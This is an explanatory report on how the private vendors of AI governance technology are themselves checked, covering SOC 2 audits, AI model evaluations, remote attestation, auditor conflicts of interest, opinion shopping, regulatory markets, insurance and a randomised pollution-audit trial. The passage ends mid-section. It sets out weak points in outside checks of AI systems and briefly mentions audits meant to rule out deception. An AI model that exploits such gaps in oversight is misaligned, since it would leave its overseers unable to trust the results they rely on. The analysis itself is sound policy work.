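# Who checks the private vendors of AI governance technology

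## What governance technology is and why its sellers have to be trusted

Governance technology is the software, hardware and testing services that organisations use to show that they follow a rule or keep a safety commitment. Private firms sell much of it. A bank buys software that screens its customers against sanctions lists, a cloud company buys a platform that collects proof of its security controls, and an AI developer hires a laboratory to test whether its new model would help someone write malicious software. Each buyer wants both the work and a statement about it to show to others.

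A relying party is anyone who acts on a statement without repeating the check behind it, such as a regulator, a customer, an insurer or a voter. The verifier is the person, firm or tool that does the checking. Relying parties usually have little choice but to trust the verifier. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so publishing more would not remove the need for a verifier. They also expect most governments to have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists to do the checking themselves.

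The trade is young. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms, though, make up a fairly small part of that market. Laws passed in 2026 add to demand.

### What is sold

Compliance platforms gather evidence. Vanta's platform collects it from systems the customer already uses, such as its cloud account and code repository. The platform tests the evidence automatically and files each item under every standard it applies to. An outside auditor then works from that file. Vanta says it has more than 100 partner audit firms and that auditors have completed more than 20,000 audits through the platform.

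The usual end product is a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on a company's security controls that many business customers demand. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, the American accountants' body, stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that the report is not a certification. It gives a licensed accountant's opinion on one to five subjects: security, confidentiality, privacy, processing integrity and availability. Two companies can therefore both hold clean SOC 2 reports even though their accountants examined quite different things.

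Monitoring tools repeat a check between audits. Vanta's platform also tests security controls continuously, so it can catch a setting changed in March before an audit in December. AI testing has little that is comparable. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments of AI systems were one-off snapshots, while developers frequently updated the systems without giving assessors renewed access.

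Evaluations and audits of AI are services more than products. An evaluation measures some property of a model or of the organisation that runs it; an audit is a systematic examination of evidence against a claim or a standard. The British Standards Institution, for instance, sells a service that tests a client's algorithms, models and datasets, using a published technical standard to measure bias. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the AI developer Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues rank that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels, which is also the best that current practice offers. (Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, which says something about how small this field is.)

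The last kind of product is a technical proof. Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip about what software it is running, which an outsider can check. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference design for the internet, describes the steps. When a device starts, code in its read-only memory measures the next program before launching it, and that program measures the operating system. The device then signs the measurements, and a verifier compares them with known-good values and signs a result. The device can present this result, like a passport, to many relying parties, none of which repeats the comparison. Fingerprint login already uses this method. The user's device checks the fingerprint, so the website needs evidence that the device is trustworthy. For AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined have piloted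 secure enclaves, which are sealed-off computing environments where an outsider can evaluate a model without the developer exposing its secrets.

### One claim, from developer to regulator

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that an outside firm tested its model for help with cyberattacks and that the model passed. Somebody takes another's word at each of these points:

1. The developer hands over a model. The testing firm takes the developer's word that customers will get the same model with the same safeguards. Most evaluators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs.
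2. The firm designs a test. The regulator takes the firm's word that the test measures help with cyberattacks and that the pass mark means something. Often the client has a hand in both. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she works out what "good" means together with the client every single time, for want of clear standards.
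3. The firm runs the test. The same input can produce different outputs on different days, so the regulator also takes its word on how many runs it made and whether it counted them all.
4. The firm writes up the result. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work under confidential contracts, and the public summary sometimes leaves the evaluator unnamed. The regulator trusts that the summary matches the findings.
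5. A higher body may vouch for the firm. The regulator then takes that body's word that the firm is competent and impartial.
6. The developer updates the model. Unless somebody tests again, the regulator takes the developer's word that the old result still holds.

The sentence "tested and passed" reads the same whether all of these steps were sound or none were. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels to label the difference. At the lower levels the auditor accepts much of what the company supplies, while at the highest the auditor has seen enough to rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

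### Who holds which role

| Role | What the holder does | In a SOC 2 examination | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool vendor | Supplies software that gathers or tests evidence | A compliance platform | A maker of test suites or testing platforms |
| Auditor | Examines the evidence and signs a conclusion | A licensed accounting firm | A testing company, non-profit or standards body |
| Accreditor | Vouches for the auditor | Licensing boards and peer review do a similar job | Mostly missing |
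| Regulator | Sets rules and punishes breaches | State authorities, for the accountants | Depends on the country and the use |
| Relying party | Acts on the conclusion | The business customer | A regulator, insurer, business user or the public |

Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that a verifier is competent and impartial. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, issues it and is developing a scheme for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That scheme covers people who inspect an organisation's procedures, so a regulator could not use it to judge whether a laboratory can test a model for dangerous abilities.

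One firm often holds several roles. Some vendors of SOC 2 software sell a package that includes the accountant's examination and fixes the accountant's fee. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an ethics guide from 2026, warns members about these packages and about contracts that let the vendor sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, set the deadline, or charge the auditor for access to the evidence. An auditor that gets most of its clients through one vendor's referrals has a reason to keep that vendor happy, even if the vendor never asks for anything. Roles overlap differently in AI, where OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors but have assessed the safety of each other's systems.

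The label given to an audit does not establish whether the auditor is independent. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, set out the usual convention: a first-party audit is a company's check of its own product, a second-party audit is a check by or for someone with a contract with the company, and a third-party audit is a check by an ostensibly independent body. But some people call a consultant a third party even when the company being audited hired and paid them. Here, "auditee-pays" means that the organisation under examination chooses and pays its verifier.

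### How the arrangement fails

A verifier has a conflict of interest when it gains more from one answer than from another. Industry professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) described company bonuses that depended on obtaining certification. They also described external auditors who, in some cases, discussed certification with the company before publishing their official findings. Participants thought that paying the auditor cast doubt on the auditor's objectivity. These interviews are evidence of pressure and perception, but they do not measure how many certificates were undeserved.

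Vendor compromise occurs when an attacker or insider takes over a verifier's product, keys or data. Even an honest verifier can be compromised, and whoever steals its signing key can issue statements that look exactly like its own. The basic trust model in the remote attestation architecture assumes that nobody has compromised the verifier between the moment the relying party accepts its key and the moment the device produces its evidence. A verifier may also hold its clients' secrets, which give attackers another reason to target it.

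Lock-in occurs when replacing a vendor is so hard that its customers or regulator tolerate its failures. It can grow out of real convenience. One audit firm credits its software link to Vanta with saving more than 5,000 hours of manual work, and an auditor or client that leaves such a platform has to go back to doing that work by hand or rebuild the link elsewhere. A regulator can also be locked in if it comes to doubt the only firm able to run a required test.

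Verifiers can also be incompetent. From the outside this can look just like corruption, but changing who pays the verifier would not fix it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition products. Raji and colleagues report that for years it did not measure how error rates differed between demographic groups, which they attribute to limited capacity. It therefore overlooked that some products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The tools can be at fault too. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. British assurance firms also report difficulty finding staff with the right mix of skills.

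### Who checks the checker

The obvious remedy for doubts about a verifier is a second body to oversee it. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN told Fathom, an advocacy group, that a paid auditor will always face "the perception of loss of impartiality", and that accreditors exist to hold auditors to the rules. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to revoke a firm's accreditation. The Partnership on AI recommends complaints procedures, investigations and deregistration. Under all of these arrangements, somebody still has to judge whether the accreditor is competent and impartial.

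Remote attestation is a small example of the regress. A relying party that doubts a verifier can ask it to prove what software it is running. But the relying party can appraise that proof only if it trusts the maker of the verifier's chip, whose key it keeps in a protected list. Security engineers call an entry on such a list a *trust anchor*, which one definition in NIST's glossary describes as an authority "for which trust is assumed".

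One way to end the regress is to stop at a body that everybody agrees to trust. This takes little effort, because each relying party needs a relationship with only one institution, and it works for people with no technical skill. But an error at the top passes down to everyone at once.

The other way is a check that others can repeat. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) built its proposals around verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that outsiders can assess with evidence and argument. It also recommended public funding of computing power so that academics could test industry's claims. In the face recognition case, the Algorithmic Justice League, an outside research and advocacy group, ran its own audit, Gender Shades, and measured what the official tester had left out. Repeating a check takes access, money and skill, though, and developers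 of the most capable models mostly keep those models closed. Most people will never repeat a check even when they can, so they depend on the chance that someone else will.

### Older industries with the same problem

Voting machines resemble AI systems in that private firms write software that voters cannot inspect, laboratories test it, and election officials rely on the certificate. But with paper ballots, people can recount the votes without trusting the software, whereas a language model leaves no such independent record of whether it behaved safely.

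A certificate authority (CA) uses a digital signature to certify that a cryptographic key belongs to a given website. Browsers accept certificates from every CA on a built-in list, much as a regulator might accept findings from any accredited AI tester. But a certificate states one narrow fact, while a tester who calls a model safe is judging how it would behave in situations that nobody has yet tried.

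Regtech is technology and services that help firms, mostly financial ones, meet regulatory duties. As in AI testing, the regulated firm picks and pays the vendor, and the supervisor relies on the output. But financial rules are old and detailed enough that a supervisor often knows what a correct output looks like, while AI testers still set their criteria separately for each client.

### What each kind of evidence can show

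- Economic models can show when a self-interested verifier would shade its report, given stated assumptions about fees, penalties and reputation. They cannot show how often it happens.
- Experiments that vary who chooses and pays the verifier can show cause and effect, in the industry and country where the researchers ran them.
- Hostile code reviews of voting machines can show what certification missed. A flaw that reviewers find is not proof that anyone used it.
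- The record of certificate authorities can show how real compromises came to light and whether the culprits lost their position.
- Case reports from financial and security compliance can show how a failure unfolded, though not its frequency, because quiet successes and undetected failures leave no report.
- Market records can show concentration, takeovers and the cost of switching. They measure dependence on a vendor, not the quality of its work.
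- AI evaluators' own disclosures can show which payments and access terms they admit to.
- Engineering prototypes can show that a check is possible at a certain scale and cost, which is some way from showing that developers will accept it.
- Legal texts can show who owes which duty to whom, and whether anyone has the power to remove a bad verifier.

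## Economic models of a verifier paid by the party it checks

Verifiers that take money from the organisations they check have a standard defence: cheating would ruin them. Their signature sells only while relying parties believe it. Economists can write this argument as an inequality. Let F be what the verifier gains by granting a false pass, V the future business it would lose if the false pass came to light, and p the chance of exposure. A verifier that cares only about money refuses the false pass when

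F < p × V.

Suppose a testing firm would gain $2 million by passing a model that it ought to fail, and exposure would cost it $30 million in later work. The firm stays honest only if the probability of exposure, p, is above 2/30, or about 6.7%. At lower probabilities, it expects to profit from cheating, even though the loss from exposure is fifteen times the gain.

F is easy to underestimate because it includes more than the fee. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator who is offered a job by the company he is testing, at four times his salary plus shares. The evaluator also worries that the company won't invite him back after a harsh report. If such prospects raise F to $3 million, the firm in the example will stay honest only if the chance of exposure is at least 10%.

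Legal immunity reduces the expected loss in the inequality. A verifier that victims can sue stands to lose damages as well as customers. With $20 million of damages at stake on top of the lost business, the threshold for p drops to 4%, and immunity raises it back to 6.7%. Immunity probably lowers p too, since lawsuits are one way that internal documents come out. A captive market has a similar effect. If the law requires developers to buy a certificate and only two or three firms may issue one, a disgraced firm might keep half its clients, which halves V and doubles the threshold to 13.3%. Slow harm raises the threshold further. At a 10% discount rate, a $30 million loss ten years from now is equivalent to about $11.6 million today, so p has to exceed 17%. After ten years, it may also be hard to connect the harm to the test.

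A verifier can also cheat by not doing the work. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) models this for credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. An agency charges c for a rating and either spends e to produce it honestly or skips the work and assigns a random grade. In the model, everyone learns the truth at the end of each period, so skipping the work pays only once. If β is today's value of a dollar earned next period, honest work pays better when (c − e)/(1 − β) > c, which simplifies to c > e/β. With β at 0.9 and an honest test costing $100,000, the price has to exceed about $111,000. If competition pushes the price lower, the agency has too little future profit to protect. A very cheap audit is therefore a bad sign. AI testers face weaker discipline than these agencies because no year-end event reveals whether a model was safe.

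### Shopping for a pass

Even when every verifier is honest, a developer can get a false pass by opinion shopping, which means hiring several verifiers and publishing only the best result. Suppose each verifier wrongly passes an unsafe system 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the developer hires three, all three catch the problem with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the developer gets at least one pass to publish 27.1% of the time.

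A relying party who sees only the one good report will underestimate the risk that the system is unsafe. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and each firm passes 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. A pass from a single test then leaves a 10% chance that the system is unsafe. If the pass is the best of three independent results, the chance is about 21%.

If all three firms run the same test suite and make the same mistakes, the developer gains nothing by shopping among them, and the false-pass rate stays at 10%. For the same reason, a relying party learns nothing from a second opinion.

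If developers must disclose every result, a relying party can insist on passes from three firms. An unsafe system then gets through only 0.1% of the time if the firms' errors are independent, but still 10% of the time if their errors are identical. Requiring three passes also blocks more safe systems. If each firm wrongly fails one safe system in ten and their errors are independent, together they block 27% of safe systems. The disclosure rule also has to cover abandoned tests, because otherwise a developer that hears informally that it is going to fail can cancel the contract before there is a result to disclose.

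### The Credit Ratings Game

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), prompted by the collapse of top-rated securities in 2007 and 2008, models both lying by rating agencies and shopping for good grades by issuers, the companies selling the investments. A rating agency posts its fee, then studies an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad and gets an imperfect signal of its quality. The agency proposes a grade to the issuer, which decides whether to buy and publish it. No issuer buys a bad grade, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. If the investment defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied and, if it did, ignore its grades from then on.

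The outcome depends on how many investors are trusting. Sophisticated investors understand how the agency makes its money and discount its grades accordingly. Trusting investors take grades at face value and assume an ungraded investment is average. They aren't necessarily stupid; Bolton and colleagues give the example of pension fund managers, whose pay barely depends on how the investment turns out.

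In a hypothetical example, an issuer without a grade can sell to everyone and take $6 million. With a good grade, it could take $20 million if all investors were trusting. If 60% are trusting and the rest stay away, it takes $12 million, so it would pay up to $6 million for the grade. If only 40% are trusting, it takes $8 million and would pay up to $2 million. An agency that expects lying to cost it $4 million in reputation will lie when 60% of investors are trusting, but not when 40% are. The model therefore predicts the most inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. It also predicts more lenient grades for issuers that bring large or repeat business.

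Competition between agencies can reduce total benefit. Bolton and colleagues show that two honest agencies produce less benefit than one, because the issuer gets two chances at a flattering grade and trusting investors don't treat a missing grade as a warning. Two honest agencies still produce more benefit than a single dishonest one. When agencies inflate their grades, the market does worse than with no agencies at all.

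In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three big rating agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront, whatever the grade. In the model, this stops the agencies from lying about grades, but issuers can still keep a bad grade unpublished. If the agencies must also disclose every grade, the outcome is the best that their information allows. But an agency that has already been paid can skimp on analysis, so Bolton and colleagues want someone to inspect its methods as well.

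For AI, a large share of the parties relying on a tester's results are probably trusting, since few business customers could repeat a test for dangerous abilities. The assumption that investors always spot a lie after a default fits AI poorly. Bolton and colleagues call it "somewhat extreme" even for bonds, and a bond default is at least a public event with a date. An AI system may cause harm that nobody traces back to it, and investigators would need the tester's raw results to tell a lie from an honest mistake. Reputation should therefore restrain AI testers less than it restrains the rating agencies in the model.

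### Regulatory markets

Some scholars still want private verifiers to compete, provided that government sets the terms. Clark and Hadfield (2019), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed such a scheme, and Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, updated it. (Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when the proposal first appeared and now works at Anthropic, so he has been employed by two of the companies that such a market would regulate.) It works like this:

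1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Companies and non-profits apply for licences as private regulators and have to show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires the businesses it wants to regulate to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. Each business chooses its own.
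4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors compliance and penalises violations. It may also build tools, such as software that regularly samples a bank's transactions.
5. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome and keeps the competition between them fair.

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures cannot turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough. Industry standards bodies can, but that leaves unelected people to decide how much risk the public should bear for the sake of innovation. In a regulatory market, elected governments set the goals, and specialists compete to find ways of meeting them. The market is also supposed to attract money and talent that the public sector lacks. Clark and Hadfield note that in 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on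 research and development alone. A private regulator could also hold licences in many countries, even where their governments want different outcomes.

Clark and Hadfield themselves list the credit rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings about mixing public and private oversight. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) raises the same concern to argue against American bills that would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers. Developers would typically choose and pay their IVO, so they could shop for a lenient one. The proposed remedy is for government to revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but Weil replies that a public body would need technical expertise to second-guess their judgments, and government's lack of that expertise was the justification for outsourcing.

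How serious this problem is depends on the outcome being regulated. A government can count fraudulent payments without understanding the software that approved them. The gravest AI risks are catastrophes that have not happened yet, so a government would have to judge the private regulators' methods instead of counting outcomes. Weil's objection is hard to answer in those cases.

### How to pay a private regulator

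Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, ask how a government should reward regulators in such a market. They model 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. The companies compete to bring a new AI capability to market, and one that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. A diligent regulator pays for good tools and staff and, in the main simulations, catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A lax regulator saves the money and catches none. Regulators move first, and companies see which kind they face. Some companies are always safe, some always unsafe, and some safe only under a diligent regulator.

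The government can offer a bounty, which a regulator receives only when it catches an unsafe company. Or it can offer what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive: it pays every regulator, and takes the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. Their main simulations set the cost of diligence at 1 and the payment at 1.2, which gives regulators these earnings:

| How companies behave | Bounty, diligent regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant, diligent regulator | Vigilant, lax regulator |
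|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a diligent regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, the lax regulator earns more in every row. A bigger bounty would not fix this. A bounty above 1.67 would make diligence profitable against companies that are always unsafe, but those companies would learn to act safely whenever the regulator was diligent. The regulator would then catch nobody and earn nothing, so it would stop paying for its tools, and the companies would become unsafe again. In Bova and colleagues' model, players copy their more successful peers and occasionally try a new strategy. With bounties, the regulators end up lax and the companies act as if there were no regulatory market.

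The vigilant incentive rewards deterrence, so a diligent regulator gets paid when its companies behave safely. It works imperfectly because a lax regulator earns more when companies are safe out of habit (top row of the table). Regulators then grow complacent, and unsafe behaviour returns for a while.

The scheme also depends on the government finding what the regulators missed, and the table assumes it always does. If it finds only a share d of the misses, a lax regulator with unsafe companies keeps 1.2 × (1 − d) on average, and diligence is more profitable only if d is above 83%. Raising the payment to 2 lowers that threshold to 50%. This condition is the same as the reputation inequality, where F is the saved cost, p is the government's chance of finding the miss and V is the payment.

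Bova and colleagues warn against simply paying regulators more, since very large payments keep them strict even where society would prefer companies to move fast. In their model, a single government regulator with the same 60% detection rate deters more unsafe behaviour than the market does, but holds back far more harmless development. The model leaves out collusion and does not let companies pay more for a lenient regulator, though they expect companies would do this. The model is stronger evidence against bounties than for regulatory markets.

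### Getting the money from somebody else

Rating agencies sold their ratings to investors, starting with John Moody in 1909, and switched to charging issuers in the 1970s. A common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings for free. When users pay for reports, each would rather read one that someone else bought. Suppose a test costs $400,000 and would save a model's customers $1 million in total. A buyers' group that captures 30% of the benefit gets only $300,000, so it won't commission the test, even though the total savings exceed the cost. Cole and Cooley show that the market produces less information as the captured share shrinks.

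Users have biases too. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, defends the issuer-pays system and points out that investors want a harsh rating before they buy, because it lowers the price, and a slow downgrade afterwards, because it makes their holdings look sound. Weil raises a further problem in AI, where much of the harm would fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers and who have no say in what test anyone buys.

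A central pool avoids the free-rider problem. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would create an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, getting it started. The leading AI companies would pay into the fund jointly, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. No single company could then threaten to switch to another assessor, but the companies together could still withhold money if they were unhappy with the fund. A compulsory levy would prevent that.

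Mandel objects to a similar plan for bonds, in which a central body would assign rating agencies at random for a fixed fee. An average agency would get as much work as an excellent one, so it would have little reason to invest in better analysis. Somebody would also have to decide which agencies stay on the list. A pool could partly address these problems by repeating a sample of assessments and sending more work to the firms whose results hold up, but that costs money and needs a competent manager.

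### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

Weil, a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance and letting the insurers do the verifying. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money on claims. If the true chance of a $500 million claim is 2% a year, the cover costs the insurer an average of $10 million a year. An insurer that estimates the chance at 0.5% and charges $2.5 million loses an average of $7.5 million a year. The insurer could still hire an outside testing firm, but that firm would answer to a client that wants an accurate assessment. The government would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers can pay claims, which takes no expertise in AI.

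Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and Weil thinks this works because the people at risk from a faulty product, such as a toaster, are mostly the people who buy it.

Insurance is a weak check on rare catastrophes. If a disaster that would cost $1 trillion has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $100 million a year. But an insurer with $5 billion of capital can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year, and it has almost no financial reason to investigate the other 99.5% of the risk. Weil concedes that for such events an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would add a duty to disclose risk assessments, liability for false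 ones, and public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. He also suggests making all leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do.

Even smaller losses are hard to price. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had an accident record, and that they can charge more when evidence is limited. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies a more basic obstacle, which is that insurers cannot see which models their clients run or whether those clients' claimed safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. A financial stake gives an insurer a reason to inspect a client's model but doesn't provide access to it.

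Insurance also depends on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance without liability will probably not make companies bear the costs they cause, since there would be few claims to insure. In a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, a writer who works for an AI insurance start-up asks whether insurers will reduce harm or just use legal manoeuvres to shield their clients.

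Other designs change who holds the risk. Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the run's risk. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests a mutual insurer funded by the leading AI companies. Each company would lose money if the others were careless, which would give it a reason to enforce standards. The mutual would have better access to expertise than an ordinary insurer, but it would put the developers in charge of their own verifier.

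### The case that the payer is not the main problem

Cole and Cooley think the problem with credit ratings comes from their use in regulation, not from who pays for them. From the 1930s onwards, American regulators wrote ratings into their rules, for instance by barring banks from holding bonds without a good grade. Ratings then determined what some investors could hold, as well as giving them information. In Cole and Cooley's model, an investor who wants risky assets but may hold only top-rated ones prefers an agency that gives some risky assets the top grade. The investor isn't fooled, because everyone knows the agency does this. The investor wants the rating as a way around the rule, and would want it whether investors or issuers paid.

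Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) reach a compatible result in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*. Rules that favour high ratings can make ratings more or less informative, but if the advantage is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and inflates its ratings. In *Rating Agencies* (2014), an early version of their paper, Cole and Cooley called much of the regulatory worry about issuers paying "a distraction". The 2023 paper discloses that Cooley once sat on the board of managers of Standard & Poor's, one of the agencies in question.

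The argument applies directly to AI. If a pass from an IVO protects a developer in court, or if a customer may use only certified systems, then both the developer and the customer want an easy pass, whichever of them pays for it. But Cole and Cooley do not show that the payer is irrelevant. In their model, investors are less well informed when issuers pay for ratings and may hide the bad ones than when issuers must publish everything. If the payer changed while the rules stayed the same, Bolton and colleagues would expect much of the ratings inflation to disappear, while Cole and Cooley would expect most of it to remain.

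## Experiments and statistics on who pays the verifier

Data from some industries can show whether changing who pays verifiers makes them stricter. The best evidence comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at randomly selected plants. Bond ratings and car emissions tests provide much more data, but the evidence is weaker.

### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

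Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm may not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off a firm that files false reports. A plant that files no report can lose its water and electricity.

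Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. An honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and plant managers told researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants that the audit rule applied to in two industrial regions. By lot, 233 plants entered a reformed scheme and 240 stayed in the old one. The reform had four parts:

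1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the work and left a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days after the auditor.
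4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely they vary, and then averaged the results across water and air. An auditor whose water readings were 0.4 standard deviations too low and whose air readings were 0.2 too low would score −0.3. Honest errors tend to cancel out in such a score because they go in both directions, while deliberate misreporting in one direction accumulates.

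### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants in the old scheme, without warning the auditors. The table compares what auditors reported with what back-checkers found. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Particulates are the dust and soot in boiler smoke. The figures for all pollutants are derived from Duflo and colleagues' statistical estimates.

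| Share of readings | Old scheme, auditors | Old scheme, back-checks | Reformed scheme, auditors | Reformed scheme, back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates, just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, just below the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| All pollutants, at or below the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

In the old scheme, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance (85% minus 56%). The reform cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Auditors in the reformed scheme still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit, so some misreporting continued.

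Readings by auditors in the old scheme clustered just below the legal limit, but the back-checks did not. Both would have clustered there if plants had been spending just enough on filters to comply. The auditors also reported fewer very low particulate readings than the back-checkers found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample, even at a clean plant.

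Advance notice of audits can explain only a little of the gap. Plants might also have cleaned up for the auditors, who announced their visits, and not for the back-checkers, who didn't. But auditors announced their visits in the reformed scheme too, and the gap nearly closed there even though stricter auditors gave plants more reason to clean up for the day.

The reform changed how individual firms reported, and did not just attract more honest ones. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both schemes. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed scheme. The 29% figure is less certain than the effect of the reform, because the researchers chose old-scheme plants for back-checks partly to cover these 15 firms, rather than purely at random.

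### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit, a separate survey measured pollution at plants from both schemes. Average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed scheme, almost entirely because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the old scheme account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

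The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made the cuts in pollution, and many of them still broke the limit afterwards. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly at plants that risked a severe penalty, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit.

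The researchers also tested another remedy, more frequent government inspections. Their report to the trial's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives preliminary results. Increasing inspections from two to four a year produced more citations but no statistically significant fall in pollution. The estimated change in pollution was about −0.1 standard deviations, too imprecise to show that extra inspections did nothing or that they did less than the audit reform.

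### Why the trial cannot separate its four parts

Every plant in the reformed scheme got all the reforms at once, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the reforms would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would attract work even at a flat fee. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the client.

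The timing of the bonus gives some evidence about its separate effect. When it began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reformed scheme jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old scheme. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed. Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks improve accuracy. After a recent, unexpected back-check at a plant in the old scheme, auditors reported more accurately at other plants in that scheme.

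The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors, in which case the back-checkers would need checking too. A permanent scheme would also need permanent funding. Duflo and colleagues estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

The trial depended on two features of industrial pollution. The regulator had a numerical limit for each pollutant, such as 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre of smoke, which defined exactly what counted as a false pass. A second person could also repeat the measurement at the same outlet a few days later. Dishonest auditors therefore had a real chance of being caught even if no disaster occurred.

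### When Standard & Poor's changed its payer

Nobody has run such a trial on credit ratings, but the industry's history provides a natural experiment. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. During those four years, the two agencies often rated the same bond, with the issuer paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

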